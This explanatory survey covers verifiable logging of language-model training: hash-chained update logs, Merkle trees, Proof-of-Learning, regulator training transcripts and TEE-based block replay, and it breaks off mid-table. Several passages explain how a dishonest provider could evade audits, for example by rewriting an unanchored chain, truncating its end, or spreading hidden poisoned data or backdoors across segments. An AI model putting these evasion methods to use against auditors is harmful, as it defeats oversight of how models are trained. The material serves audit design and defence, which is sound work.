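# Verifiable logging of continual learning and full-parameter training in large language models

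## How a language model changes and what a log can record

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a list of numbers that often runs to billions in current models. Training changes these numbers so that the model predicts text better. Developers keep changing them after the first release to add knowledge, fix a fault or remove someone's data, and each change replaces the old model with a slightly different one. Outsiders may have a copy of the latest weights, or only access to a service that runs on them. Even with a copy, they can learn very little about how the weights were produced. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gives this as a reason why tampering during training is so hard to detect afterwards.

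In verifiable logging, the provider (the organisation that trains the model) records each change to the model's weights in a form that an outside auditor can check. An update is one recorded change, and it can be as small as a single training step or as large as a whole release. A claim to log "every update" is therefore unclear unless the provider says how much training counts as one update.

The most ordinary reason to keep such a log is to investigate complaints that arrive late. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot advises customers on mortgages. Months after getting advice, a customer learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank must know which version of the chatbot was in use when it gave the advice, whether anyone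 had applied an emergency fix, and who had approved it. At many organisations, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. A good log would let the bank trace the fault to a particular update and restore the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from before that update.

Deletion requests are another reason to keep logs. European data protection law gives people a right to erasure, and a provider that claims to have removed someone's records from a model needs a way to show it. Governments also have an interest in logs, beyond the record-keeping duties already in law. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers of large models store a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, so that inspectors can confirm compliance with national rules or an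 international agreement.

### One training step

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large training runs, breaks a training step into three operations. In the forward pass, the model receives a batch of text samples and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally, the optimiser uses the gradient to move the weights in a direction that should lower the loss.

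AdamW, a widely used optimiser, does not simply follow the latest gradient. For each weight it keeps two running averages, *m* for past gradients and *v* for their squares. When a new gradient *g* arrives, it computes

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

and moves the weight by roughly −η*m*/√*v*, where η is the learning rate. (The full rule also corrects both averages early in training and shrinks every weight a little at each step.) These averages are the optimiser state, and they matter more than one might guess. Take β₁ = 0.9 and a weight whose new gradient is 0.1. If the stored average was also 0.1, the new average is 0.1 and the weight goes down. If the stored average was −0.1, the new one is −0.08 and the weight goes up. Two models can have identical weights, receive the identical batch and still move apart.

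So a step takes in more than weights and data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write it as

(θᵢ₊₁, *s*ᵢ₊₁) = *f*(θᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ)

with θ for the weights, *s* for the optimiser state and *d* for the batch. The letter *f* covers a good deal. Berghoff's list of what an auditor needs in order to repeat a run includes the loss function, the optimisation method, the random seeds and the hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the developer chooses). It also includes an index of which training items went into which step. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, adds the learning-rate schedule, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, and even the order in which the hardware sums numbers, since computers round as they add.

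X tested how much the grouping of examples matters, using a model of about 160 million weights and four different deletion requests. One run kept every batch position and gave the deleted examples zero weight. Another removed the deleted examples and moved the remaining ones up to fill the gaps. Both runs trained on the same remaining text, but they ended in different states in all four cases. An unordered list of the training data is therefore not enough to determine the resulting model.

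Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) therefore reject checkpoints that hold only the weights in *ReplayAudit*, which describes a system for auditing training that a client has outsourced. Their checkpoints also hold the optimiser's averages and step counters, the state of the random-number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. Even this may not be enough to reproduce the training exactly on a different machine. PyTorch is a widely used training library, and its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across software releases or platforms.

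### How much changes, and for how long

Full-parameter training can change every weight at every step. The delta, which is the weights after an update minus the weights before it, can therefore have as many entries as the model has weights.

Adapters avoid this. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In LoRA, the best-known method, a frozen weight matrix W₀ gets a correction, so that the model computes with

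W = W₀ + (α/*r*)BA

where A and B are thin matrices, α is a scaling constant and *r*, the rank, sets how thin they are. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank of 8 requires only 65,536 trainable ones, or roughly 0.4%. An auditor can check the frozen part once and afterwards attend to the small part alone. *AuditableLLM* (2025), a logging framework that claims to cover full-parameter training as well, builds this convenience into its formal description: the base model is a constant, and its experiments train only LoRA adapters. Full-parameter training offers no such constant, and each record has to account for the whole model.

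The other difference is duration. A single training run ends, so its log has a last entry. In continual learning, each round of training starts from the result of the previous one and uses new data or new tasks, with no planned end. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, names catastrophic forgetting, the loss of general abilities learned earlier, as the main risk of continuing a model's pre-training on new text. A common remedy is to mix some of the old data into the new.

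That remedy complicates the log. A document may be reused in several later rounds, and a request to delete it then applies to all of them. The log also needs a separate record of each transition between rounds, because the developer may carry over the optimiser state or reset it, and this choice affects the next weights. Since users may have interacted with any version of the model, an auditor must check more than the newest one.

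### Digests, chains, trees and commitments

Copying billions of weights into a log at each update would be unwieldy, so most designs use digests instead. A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from data. SHA-256, a standard hash function, returns a 256-bit digest whether the input is one word or an entire model. The same input always gives the same digest, even a tiny change to the input gives a quite different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same digest.

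A hash chain puts digests in order by including the previous record's digest in each record. Suppose a model has a single weight, and three updates add 12, 30 and 5 to it. A toy hash function multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the new change and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 50, the first update gives 7 × 50 + 12 = 362, so its digest is 62. The next two digests are 64 and 53. If someone changes the second record from 30 to 31, its digest becomes 65 and the third becomes 60.

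| Update | Recorded change | Original digest | Digest after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 30, later edited to 31 | 64 | 65 |
| 3 | 5 | 53 | 60 |

If the editor leaves the old digests in place, anyone who redoes the sums finds the mismatch at the second record. If the editor recomputes them, the chain is consistent again and ends in 60, so only an auditor who noted the 53 before the edit can detect the change. A chain therefore needs an external anchor, which is a digest deposited with an outside party before any dispute arises.

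Another weakness of the toy function is that a forger can make the altered chain end in 53 by changing the third update from 5 to 98. With SHA-256, no computer could feasibly find such a substitute.

Real records hold more than one number. In *AuditableLLM* each record contains an identifier, a description of the operation (its type and its reason, for instance), a digest of the delta, the previous digest and a timestamp. The framework computes the new end of the chain as

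*hₜ* = H(*hₜ*₋₁ ‖ H(μₜ ‖ *h*_Δθₜ ‖ *t*))

where H is SHA-256, μₜ is the description, *h*_Δθₜ is the digest of the delta, *t* is the time and ‖ means "followed by".

An auditor checks a chain by going through it from a trusted point, which is awkward when they want only one record out of thousands. A Merkle tree avoids this. The provider hashes each record, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single digest, the root, remains. To show that a record belongs under that root, the provider discloses the record and one neighbouring digest for each level of the tree. For 1,024 records, that is ten digests, and the other 1,023 records stay private. Berghoff uses Merkle trees so that an auditor can examine a few stretches of training without receiving all the data.

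When the provider publishes a digest before revealing the contents it was computed from, the digest serves as a commitment, because the provider can no longer change the contents without causing a mismatch. Xia and colleagues add a salt of 256 random bits to each record before hashing it. Without a salt, an outsider could guess the contents of a short record, hash the guesses and look for a match.

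### Four questions for a log

An auditor might use a log to check four things: whether the record is unaltered, whether a given set of weights matches it, whether the stated procedure produced those weights, and whether anything is missing. A log can be conclusive on one of these questions but provide no evidence on another.

With chains and commitments, an auditor can detect changes to a log, provided an anchor exists. Checking that a model matches the log is nearly as simple, since the auditor hashes the weights and compares the result with the log. This requires access to the weights, which a customer who only sends questions to a remote service doesn't have.

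Verifying the training procedure is much harder. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger with four checks. The auditor recomputes the digest of the dataset, follows the hash chain to its end, compares the first and last weights with their recorded digests, and confirms that the recorded evaluation results agree with the entries. The paper acknowledges that a ledger can pass all four checks even if the training itself went wrong. A hash can be computed for a false statement as easily as for a true one, and Xia and colleagues make the same point about their own sealed records.

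Repeating the training and comparing the results is the obvious check, but it takes a great deal of computing power. Lecture slides from Linköping University (2025) estimate that training Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, would take one A100 chip about 71,600 days. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government auditor who repeated every developer's training would need as much computing power as all developers combined. Berghoff stresses that a successful repetition confirms which data the provider used but does not show that the data were harmless, so finding poisoned samples requires a separate search.

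If someone deletes a record after the auditor has anchored it, the chain exposes the deletion, but it cannot expose an update that the provider never logged. Berghoff gives an example in which the log shows an ordinary number of steps between two checkpoints, but the provider took many more and added a large amount of poisoned data. An auditor who does not re-run that stretch has no guarantee that the logged number of steps is correct. Even re-running every recorded stretch would not reveal a second copy of the model that the provider trained elsewhere and never logged.

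### What the auditor assumes about the provider

How much these gaps matter depends on the provider. *AuditableLLM* assumes a provider that trains as stated but may later edit, remove or reorder records to hide something. It calls this provider "honest-but-curious", a loose use of the term, which in cryptography usually means a party that follows the rules but tries to learn secrets. An anchored hash chain gives most of the protection needed against such a provider, because the log was true when the provider wrote it and the chain makes later changes detectable.

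A fully malicious provider can train in private, then fabricate a consistent log of the whole history that leads to the right final weights. *AuditableLLM* places this case outside its scope. Choi and colleagues point out that a crude forgery is easy, because the provider can claim that the random starting weights happened to equal the final ones. They therefore consider a transcript trustworthy only if the provider cannot find a different dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights, and the auditor can detect checkpoints that did not come from the claimed training.

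Choi and colleagues, like Shavit, expect such a provider to lie only if it believes it won't be caught. Under that assumption, spot checks are worthwhile because a moderate chance of exposure may be enough to deter lying. A bank that wants orderly records of its own chatbot can probably accept this assumption, but a state checking a rival's compliance with a treaty cannot.

Proposals for verifiable logs take four approaches. *AuditableLLM* proposes that the provider enter a digest of every update in a hash chain, which adds little overhead and works with any training method. Xia and colleagues, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, want auditors to recompute samples of the training and compare the results with the record. *VeriLoRA* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update were all correct,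 without disclosing the weights or the data. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) restricts the change itself by shipping each update as a separate file that anyone can subtract to recover the original model bit for bit.

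## The case for a hash-chained log of every update

A provider could start keeping a hash-chained log almost immediately, without changing its optimiser, buying special processors or showing anyone the weights. The log grows with the number of updates, not the size of the model, and an auditor can check it on an ordinary computer. *AuditableLLM*, by a group at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the stronger methods are too demanding for models that change often. Re-running the training takes the auditor considerable time, and cryptographic proofs require heavy computation from the provider.

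A log also makes a provider commit early to its account of each update. If the provider records every update and promptly gives the newest digest to an outsider, it must tell any lie at the time of the update, before it knows which update someone will complain about. Without a log, it could wait for the complaint and adjust its story to fit.

### One record, field by field

In the experiments in *AuditableLLM*, each update is one optimiser step, and the software writes a record for each. The record's identifier can combine an operation number with a code for the client who asked for the change. If a company fine-tunes models for many customers and one turns out to have submitted poisoned examples, the company could use these codes to find every update that used that customer's data.

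The description gives the type of update, a tag for the data and, where relevant, a legal reason such as a deletion request. The provider may add the client's digital signature and a digest of the client's request, so the client can't later deny having sent it. The digest of the delta comes next. The log doesn't contain the weights or the training data. The last two fields are the previous digest and a timestamp. The provider supplies the timestamp too, so by itself it is weak evidence of when the update happened.

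The inner hash in the chaining formula given earlier reduces the record's contents to a single digest, *cₜ* = H(μₜ ‖ *h*_Δθₜ ‖ *t*), which the outer hash links to the chain. The formula does not include the identifier. Elsewhere the paper lists operation identifiers as part of the description, in which case the chain covers them. But if an implementer follows the formula literally and stores the client's identifier in a separate field, someone could reassign an update to a different client and every digest would still match.

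### The auditor's pass

The auditor starts with an expected digest, either a fixed starting value or a later point in the chain that they already trust. At each record, they reject the log if the stored previous digest differs from the expected one. If they have the model's weights from before and after the update, they hash the difference and compare that hash with the logged digest. They then compute *cₜ* and *hₜ* and move to the next record. If no record fails, they accept the log.

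This procedure, as printed in *AuditableLLM*, stops after the last record without comparing the final digest with anything. A change to record 500 is detected only at record 501, where the stored previous digest no longer matches. The last record has no successor, so an auditor without the weights would miss a change to it. The same auditor would also miss records removed from the end of the chain. If a provider drops the third record from the three-update toy chain in the previous section, the remaining chain ends in 64 and all its links are correct.

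Any opening stretch of a valid hash chain is itself a valid chain, so checking the chain alone does not reveal whether entries have been removed from the end. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a biosecurity screening system that also keeps a hash-chained log. Its verifier can also check the log against a final digest and entry count that the auditor has kept separately. Implementations of the *AuditableLLM* procedure should add the same check.

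### What the experiments measured

The Sydney group fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights, on one workstation with an RTX 4060, a consumer graphics card. They froze the base model and trained rank-8 LoRA adapters to predict film ratings from MovieLens-small, a set of 100,000 ratings by 610 users.

The paper tests tamper detection on a log of 1,000 simulated updates by deleting a record, changing the order of records, or corrupting a digest, with 20 trials of each. The verifier caught all 60 cases and needed less than 0.04 seconds per log. The paper acknowledges that this result follows from how a hash chain works. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for audit evidence, also reports perfect detection, over 2,000 randomised trials, and gives the same explanation. Tests like these can expose a bug in the verifier. They don't show whether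 it would catch a provider that alters a record and then recomputes every later digest, because none of the three kinds of damage included that.

The cost figures are more informative. The table compares runs with and without the log.

| Measurement | Without log | With log |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 1,000 training steps | 59.6 s | 63.0 s |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 0.5539 | 0.5524 |
| Accuracy on kept data after unlearning | 0.4813 | 0.4807 |
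| Accuracy on deleted data after unlearning | 0.2435 | 0.2443 |
| Success of an attack that looks for deleted data (0.5 is guessing) | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Logging added 3.4 milliseconds per step, a slowdown of 5.7%, and computing digests took up 97.1% of the extra time. Each record was about 611 bytes, or 153 after compression, so a million compressed records would fit in roughly 150 megabytes. Checking 1,000 records took about 0.04 seconds and the training itself took about a minute, so checking was about 1,500 times faster than repeating the training. However, the two methods establish different things, so according to the paper their running times are not directly comparable.

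The small drop in accuracy is a little odd. A logger only reads the weights, and both runs used a fixed random seed and deterministic execution, so they should have scored the same. The gap of 0.0015 is about 15 predictions in a validation set of 10,000. *AuditableLLM* treats it as negligible, which is fair for practical purposes, but it suggests that something besides the log differed between the runs.

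The unlearning experiment shows that an intact chain doesn't guarantee that a person's data has been removed from the model. The group marked 10% of the training data for deletion and adjusted the adapters with an approximate method meant to remove its influence. They then attacked the models by using the loss on an example to guess whether it had been in the training data. The attack scored 0.66 against the original model, 0.59 against the unlearned model, and 0.54 against a model retrained without the deleted data. The score for the unlearned model was the same with or without the log. The provider could therefore have shown an auditor an intact chain of records marked "unlearning" for a model that still held detectable traces of the data.

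### Approvals, deployments and incidents

The bank in the mortgage example could not learn from a chain of weight changes who had approved its chatbot. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose also records such decisions. Its entries are coarser than single optimiser steps, and typically mark the start or end of a fine-tuning session, a pass through the training data, a saved checkpoint or a release.

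The design has three layers, called capture, store and use. To capture events, developers attach small pieces of code to the tools they already run. Training tools report the code version, dataset version, settings, test results and a checksum of the model. Deployment tools report which version went live, for which users and with which prompt templates, and monitoring tools report incidents and triggered safety filters. People can add approvals, waivers of a normal control, or attestations (for instance, that the data carry the right licence). Each of these entries names a responsible person and gives reasons.

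Every entry follows the same basic schema, with identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so an investigator at the bank could pull out all the entries about the mortgage assistant from the week of the complaint and read them in order. A regulator could set stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as requiring a logged approval before any deployment. Where several companies share responsibility for a system, one can give another a signed pointer to an entry, with a few non-sensitive fields, and keep the rest private.

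Ojewale and colleagues built part of this as an open-source Python library. Developers can add it to a Hugging Face training script with a few lines of code, and managers can record approvals through a command-line tool without editing the code. The library writes each event as a line in a text file, with a SHA-256 digest that covers the event and the previous digest. The chain starts from the fixed word "GENESIS". The `verify_log` function recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. The paper presents the library as a demonstration of feasibility and reports no measurements of its overhead or resistance to attack. It also says that recomputing the chain would reveal a shortened log, but this is true only if the auditor already knows where the log should end.

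The need to record decisions is probably the most durable part of the case for light logging, because a provider that adopts a heavier method will still have it. Replay or a cryptographic proof can establish how a set of weights was produced, but not who decided to release them or what the evaluation team knew that day. Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail records the order of events, and people still have to work out what caused the harm. Busy systems can also generate millions of entries, which nobody can review without good tools for searching and summarising.

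### Why an outsider must hold a digest

The *AuditableLLM* prototype keeps its log on the provider's own storage, so the provider can edit a record and rebuild the chain, as in the toy example. Rebuilding would take about 0.04 seconds per thousand records on the group's workstation.

*AuditableLLM* argues that nobody could construct a different history ending in the same digest without breaking SHA-256. This is correct, but it helps only an auditor who knows what the final digest should be. The paper lists rewriting and omission among the things the provider might attempt, and says the chain makes them detectable. Unless a copy of a digest is kept outside the provider's control, the chain exposes only careless attempts.

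Several recent papers conclude that a hash chain alone does not remove the need to trust an operator who controls the log. *QCIVET* (2026), on pipelines that combine quantum and ordinary computing, explains that the chain exposes a single edited record, but detecting a consistent rewrite of all records requires an external anchor. *BioFirewall* acknowledges that in its current release one administrator controls both the log and the verifier, and could rewrite either the whole chain or its end. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that a log inside the operator's domain may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

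The limitation is older than language models. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a log for a machine that an attacker might capture. The machine computes a keyed digest for each entry and then derives the next key with a one-way function. An attacker who takes over the machine can't recover the old keys, so they can't alter the old entries unnoticed. Entries written after the capture have no such protection. In an email that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey later wrote that these logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

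Such keys can still be useful inside a company. If the security team holds the key, an engineer who can edit the log file cannot produce a valid replacement. But these keys offer little protection against the provider as a whole, which has all of them from the first day.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, start from the harder assumption that the logger is entirely untrustworthy. In their system, the logger signs a new commitment after every entry, and whoever submitted the entry immediately passes the commitment on to auditors. If the logger knows that nobody will examine a commitment, it can tamper with whatever that commitment covers. By their definition, the log is then not tamper-evident, whatever hash function it uses.

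An auditor who holds the digest from record 400 of a training log can detect changes to records 1 to 400. The provider can still rewrite record 401 and everything after it until the auditor collects another digest. At the speed of the Sydney experiments, an auditor who collected a digest every hour would leave up to about 57,000 records open to rewriting at a time.

A single auditor might not catch a provider that keeps two chains and shows one to a regulator and the other to its customers. Each chain would be internally consistent, so the two groups would have to compare digests to discover the split. Crosby and Wallach therefore want auditors to exchange commitments, or the logger to publish them where everyone sees the same ones. They also replace the plain chain with a type of Merkle tree, because auditors will not check often if they have to read every intermediate record. For a log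 of 80 million events, they estimate that proving the presence of one event could take 800 megabytes of a plain chain, whereas their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

*AuditableLLM* already has a mechanism that could answer much of this objection. After a successful audit, the auditor issues a signed certificate that includes the chain's latest digest. If auditors keep their certificates, they can use each one to detect later changes to the history up to that point. The paper presents the certificate as evidence of compliance and says the basic design needs no external notary. The design would be better if it required a copy of the digest to be kept outside the operator's control.

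### Full-parameter training, continual learning and missing weights

*AuditableLLM* claims in its abstract to support full-parameter training and continual learning. The claim is right in a narrow sense, because SHA-256 accepts input of any length and the chaining formula doesn't depend on LoRA. A provider could hash the delta of a whole model and put the result in the same field.

The experiments don't test this. They train only adapters, in a single process on a single device, and the paper reports using none of the usual methods for splitting training across machines. Providers of large models divide the weights among many processors, so they would have to decide how to hash the pieces and in what order to combine the digests. The paper offers no procedure for either.

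The logging overhead depends on how much data is hashed, although the paper describes it as independent of model size because it treats the time per hash as fixed. Longer inputs take longer to hash, and hashing made up nearly all of the 3.4 milliseconds. According to the paper, adapters usually hold less than 1% of a model's weights, so a full-parameter delta would mean hashing at least a hundred times as much data at each step.

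The group tested continual learning even less. It ran fine-tuning and then an unlearning procedure, but no series of rounds on new data. The record format doesn't require the provider to state whether it kept or reset the optimiser state between rounds. A provider could include this in the free-text description, but the chain would be valid without it. The paper lists very large models and streaming updates as open problems.

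A more basic difficulty is that, under the paper's rules, auditors never see the weights. Checking the digest of a delta requires two consecutive versions of the weights, and the log stores neither. An auditor can therefore check the chain but has to trust the delta digests, so the log would pass even if a provider entered the digest of random bytes.

*AuditableLLM* suggests that auditors also test the model's behaviour from outside, since an unexplained shift in accuracy or fairness might reveal an unrecorded update. That could catch a large change but would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase, because ordinary test scores would stay the same.

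The delta digests still have some value as commitments, because they limit what the provider can produce if a court later orders it to hand over its old weights. This works only if the provider kept the versions of the model from before and after the disputed update. A digest of the complete weights would be easier to use, because the court could check it against a single version. Ojewale and colleagues include a checksum of the model among their training events, and a provider could easily put both kinds of digest in one log.

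### The log as a base for stronger checks

The Sydney group anticipates much of this criticism. *AuditableLLM* describes its chain as a light layer on which others can build, and names trusted timestamps, protected hardware, replay and zero-knowledge proofs as possible additions. The group sees no need to choose between a lightweight log and a strong proof. A provider could log every update and save the more demanding methods for cases that justify them.

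Xia and colleagues use a similar method. Their provider chains a record for every training step and seals the finished log, and the auditor then repeats some of the steps. Their records hold more than those of *AuditableLLM*, including digests of the full training state, the batch and the run's specification, so the auditor knows exactly what to start from and what the step should produce.

An *AuditableLLM* record commits the provider to the change in the weights. It can also include a digest of the batch, but it has no field for the optimiser state. An auditor could not safely replay a step from such a log years later, because the provider could choose whichever optimiser state gave the logged result. A hash chain is therefore a sound base for stronger checks if its records contain what those checks will need. The provider has to decide what to record before training starts, because a digest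 computed after a dispute has begun commits it to very little.

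## The case for re-running samples of the training

Supporters of replay argue that a log proves little unless someone can repeat what it records. A digest of a delta commits the provider to a particular change in the weights, but it doesn't show that the change came from the data and settings in the same record. To test this by replay, the auditor loads the weights and optimiser state from before an update, runs the recorded batches through the recorded procedure, and compares the result with the recorded weights. A false record will normally fail this test, because training on different data from the same starting point leads to different weights.

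Since re-running all of the training is too expensive, the auditor re-runs only a sample. This works if the provider commits to the whole record before it learns which parts the auditor will pick. In Berghoff's 2020 scheme, the provider signs the root of its Merkle tree, and the auditor then randomly chooses stretches of training between checkpoints to re-run.

### Proof-of-Learning

The proposals that followed mostly build on a different paper, *Proof-of-Learning*, in which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) set out to settle disputes over who owns a model. Suppose a company's model leaks and a rival claims to have trained it. The company can show a record of how the weights changed from their random starting values to their final ones. The rival has only the final weights and would find it hard to reconstruct the earlier ones. A company can also use this kind of record to check outside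 workers who do part of its training.

During training, the provider saves the weights every *k* steps, and each stretch of *k* steps counts as one update. For each step it also keeps the hyperparameters, the positions of the batch's examples in the dataset, and a digest of those examples. It encrypts the record for the auditor, signs it, and timestamps or publishes it so that nobody else can claim it later. The saved weights take up nearly all the space, and a run of *T* steps needs about *T*/*k* copies of the model.

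The auditor begins with the starting weights and uses a statistical test to see whether they look like random draws. Trained weights fail this test quickly. In the experiments, one image classifier no longer looked random after seven steps on average, and another after a single step. The auditor then measures the distance between neighbouring checkpoints and ranks these distances within each epoch (one full pass through the training data). For the few largest, they load the earlier checkpoint W*ₜ*, repeat the *k* steps to reach their own weights W′*ₜ*₊*ₖ*, and require that

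distance(W′*ₜ*₊*ₖ*, W*ₜ*₊*ₖ*) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance for the small numerical differences between machines. These differences build up over a run, which is why the auditor replays short stretches from saved checkpoints. Jia and colleagues set δ above the largest error they saw in honest replays and well below the distance between two models that separate parties had trained from scratch.

Auditors check the largest changes between checkpoints because honest training usually moves the weights a little at a time. A forger who joins two unrelated runs, or jumps towards a stolen model, leaves a large change somewhere. But Berghoff had already pointed out that a provider who expects such a check can alter the neighbouring checkpoints as well, so that no single change stands out. Researchers later found other ways to fool the original scheme.

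A provider with private data can publish only the digests and show the examples when the auditor asks. Jia and colleagues calculate that an auditor who checks a fraction *c* of the steps in each of *E* epochs will see an expected 1 − (1 − *c*)*ᴱ* of the dataset. With *c* at 10%, that is 10% after one epoch, 65% after ten, and practically all of it after the 200 epochs used in the experiments. Developers often train language models on most of the pre-training text only about once, so sampling would keep more of the data private.

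*Proof-of-Learning* also covers training that starts from an earlier model, as every round of continual learning does. The earlier model needs its own valid proof, which may depend on an even earlier one, so an honest provider's chance of passing is the product of the chances for all the proofs in the chain. If each proof had a 99% chance of passing, a chain of 50 would pass about 61% of the time. The auditor can avoid this by keeping a list of proofs they have already accepted, so that each audit tests only the newest round.

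### Training transcripts for a regulator

Shavit adapted the idea for a more capable opponent. In an ownership dispute, the thief doesn't know how the model was trained and has little reason to forge a training history if forging it costs more than training a new model. A developer that has broken a rule knows the true history and may be willing to spend twice the cost of the run to hide what it did.

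Under Shavit's proposal, the developer would commit to the settings and data in its training transcript before training, when it cannot yet know which weights they will produce. Firmware on the chips would also interrupt the work at random moments and save a digest of the part of the model in memory. If the transcript is accurate, following it has to produce weights that match these digests.

At first, the auditor receives only digests of the transcript. Later, the developer loads the actual contents onto a trusted cluster, where the auditor's tests run. The cluster is a set of machines that both sides have agreed on and that have no outside connection. The auditor can keep some of the tests secret, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

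Shavit's rule that every training run must start from random weights generated from a known seed fits continual learning poorly. The rule is meant to stop a developer from making one long run look smaller by reporting it as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. A model that keeps learning can't follow this rule, because each round does start where the last ended. The linked proofs that Jia and colleagues describe suit such a model better, as long as the auditor adds up the training across all rounds.

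Shavit left the design of reliable tests to later work, and Choi and colleagues proposed a set, most of them far cheaper than replay. They derive the random seed from the data itself:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ‖ H(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*dₐ*) ‖ *r*)

Here *d*₁ to *dₐ* are the training examples and *r* is a number the provider picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing a single character in one example changes both completely. This makes it very hard to design fake examples that push the weights in a chosen direction, because the provider doesn't know what the weights will be when the model reaches each example.

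The tests that take little compute also use the model's short-term memory of its training data. Just after a model trains on a piece of text, it predicts that text better than comparable text it hasn't seen, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure this advantage as the average loss on held-out examples minus the loss on the given example. When they trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the advantage for each stretch of data was usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. They found the same pattern in published models with up to a billion weights.

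Their combined protocol has six steps:

1. Check that the last checkpoint is the model under audit.
2. Hash the dataset to get the seed, and use it to work out the order of the data and which examples the provider held out.
3. Check that the starting weights match the seed, and reject the transcript if they don't.
4. Test about 1% of the examples in every segment between two checkpoints. The model should have memorised them better than examples from elsewhere in the run, and few should look as though the provider skipped them. Look too for sudden jumps in the held-out loss or in the distance between checkpoints. List any segment that looks wrong.
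5. Add some randomly chosen segments to the list, in case the provider added hidden data evenly throughout the run and left no unusual jump.
6. Retrain every listed segment, and accept the transcript only if the resulting weights are within a tolerance of the recorded ones.

Step 4 requires losses for four samples, each 1% of the data. Computing a loss takes about a third of the compute needed to train on the same example, so the tests use 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3%, of the original training compute. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so retraining each one on the list would add another 5.6%.

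In simulated attacks, the low-compute tests exposed a transcript that joined two different runs, and another in which the provider had invented checkpoints to hide a jump. They were worse at detecting hidden data, since an auditor can't test for examples they don't know about. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% of computer code. The memorisation scores looked normal both times, but the distance between checkpoints rose, and retraining the segment then revealed the mismatch.

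A provider that added a modest amount of data to only a few segments would escape detection. The group also says its method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers).

For continual learning, the provider can derive a new seed from each new dataset and continue training. Each dataset must be large enough that the provider can't try different orders until it finds one that suits it. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data don't yet exist when the provider would have to hash them.

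### Replaying one block at a time

An auditor who follows this protocol needs the data, the weights and hardware that can repeat the training. Customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune the provider's private model have only the data. Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE for these customers. Its replay runs on the provider's machines in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that lets an outsider check which code it ran.

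The main obstacle is memory. The group's TEE had 16 gigabytes, about the size of Llama-3.1-8B's weights in 16-bit form, which leaves no room for the rest of the training state. Training entirely inside the TEE is also slow. A small image model did fit, but it took 31 times as long as normal to train.

AFTUNE therefore replays only a small part of the model at a time. Each layer of a language model passes intermediate results, called activations, to the next, and gradients travel through the layers in reverse during the backward pass. If an auditor knows the activations that entered a group of layers, the gradients that came back from the layer after it, and the group's weights, they can recompute everything inside the group without the rest of the model.

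A block in AFTUNE is a group of neighbouring layers over several consecutive steps, for example four layers over eight steps. The provider records only the block's boundary states: the activations and gradients at the top and bottom of the group for every step, and the weights and optimiser state at the first and last step. Neighbouring blocks share boundary states, so the provider stores and hashes each one once.

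The boundary states are large, and hashing them in one long sequence would hold up training. AFTUNE instead divides each array into chunks and hashes all the chunks in parallel on the graphics processor. The ordinary processor then hashes the list of results:

H(X) = H(*h*₀ ‖ *h*₁ ‖ … ‖ *hₘ*₋₁)

The provider sends these digests to the customer during training and keeps the underlying data.

To audit a block, the customer names it, and the TEE loads the weights and optimiser state for the block's layers and checks them against the digests. For each step, the TEE also loads and checks the activations and gradients at the block's edges. It then runs the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimiser, and compares each result with the recorded one. The block fails if a digest doesn't match or a numerical difference exceeds the tolerance. The customer learns only whether the block passed.

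Jin and colleagues argue that the provider's own digests can be relied on because checking one block also checks its neighbours. A block's input is the output of the layers below, its gradients come from the layers above, and its starting weights come from the same layers in the previous block. These links lead back to the customer's own data and to the original model, whose digest the provider must publish before the contract. If the provider inserts a false state anywhere, re-running at least one block will give a result that doesn't match its digest.

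### Overhead and storage

Jin and colleagues tested full-parameter fine-tuning, which *AuditableLLM* did not. They trained two language models for 128 steps on 2,048 samples from a dataset of mental health conversations, with 16 samples per batch.

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Storage | TEE time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201.0 GB | 21.0 s |
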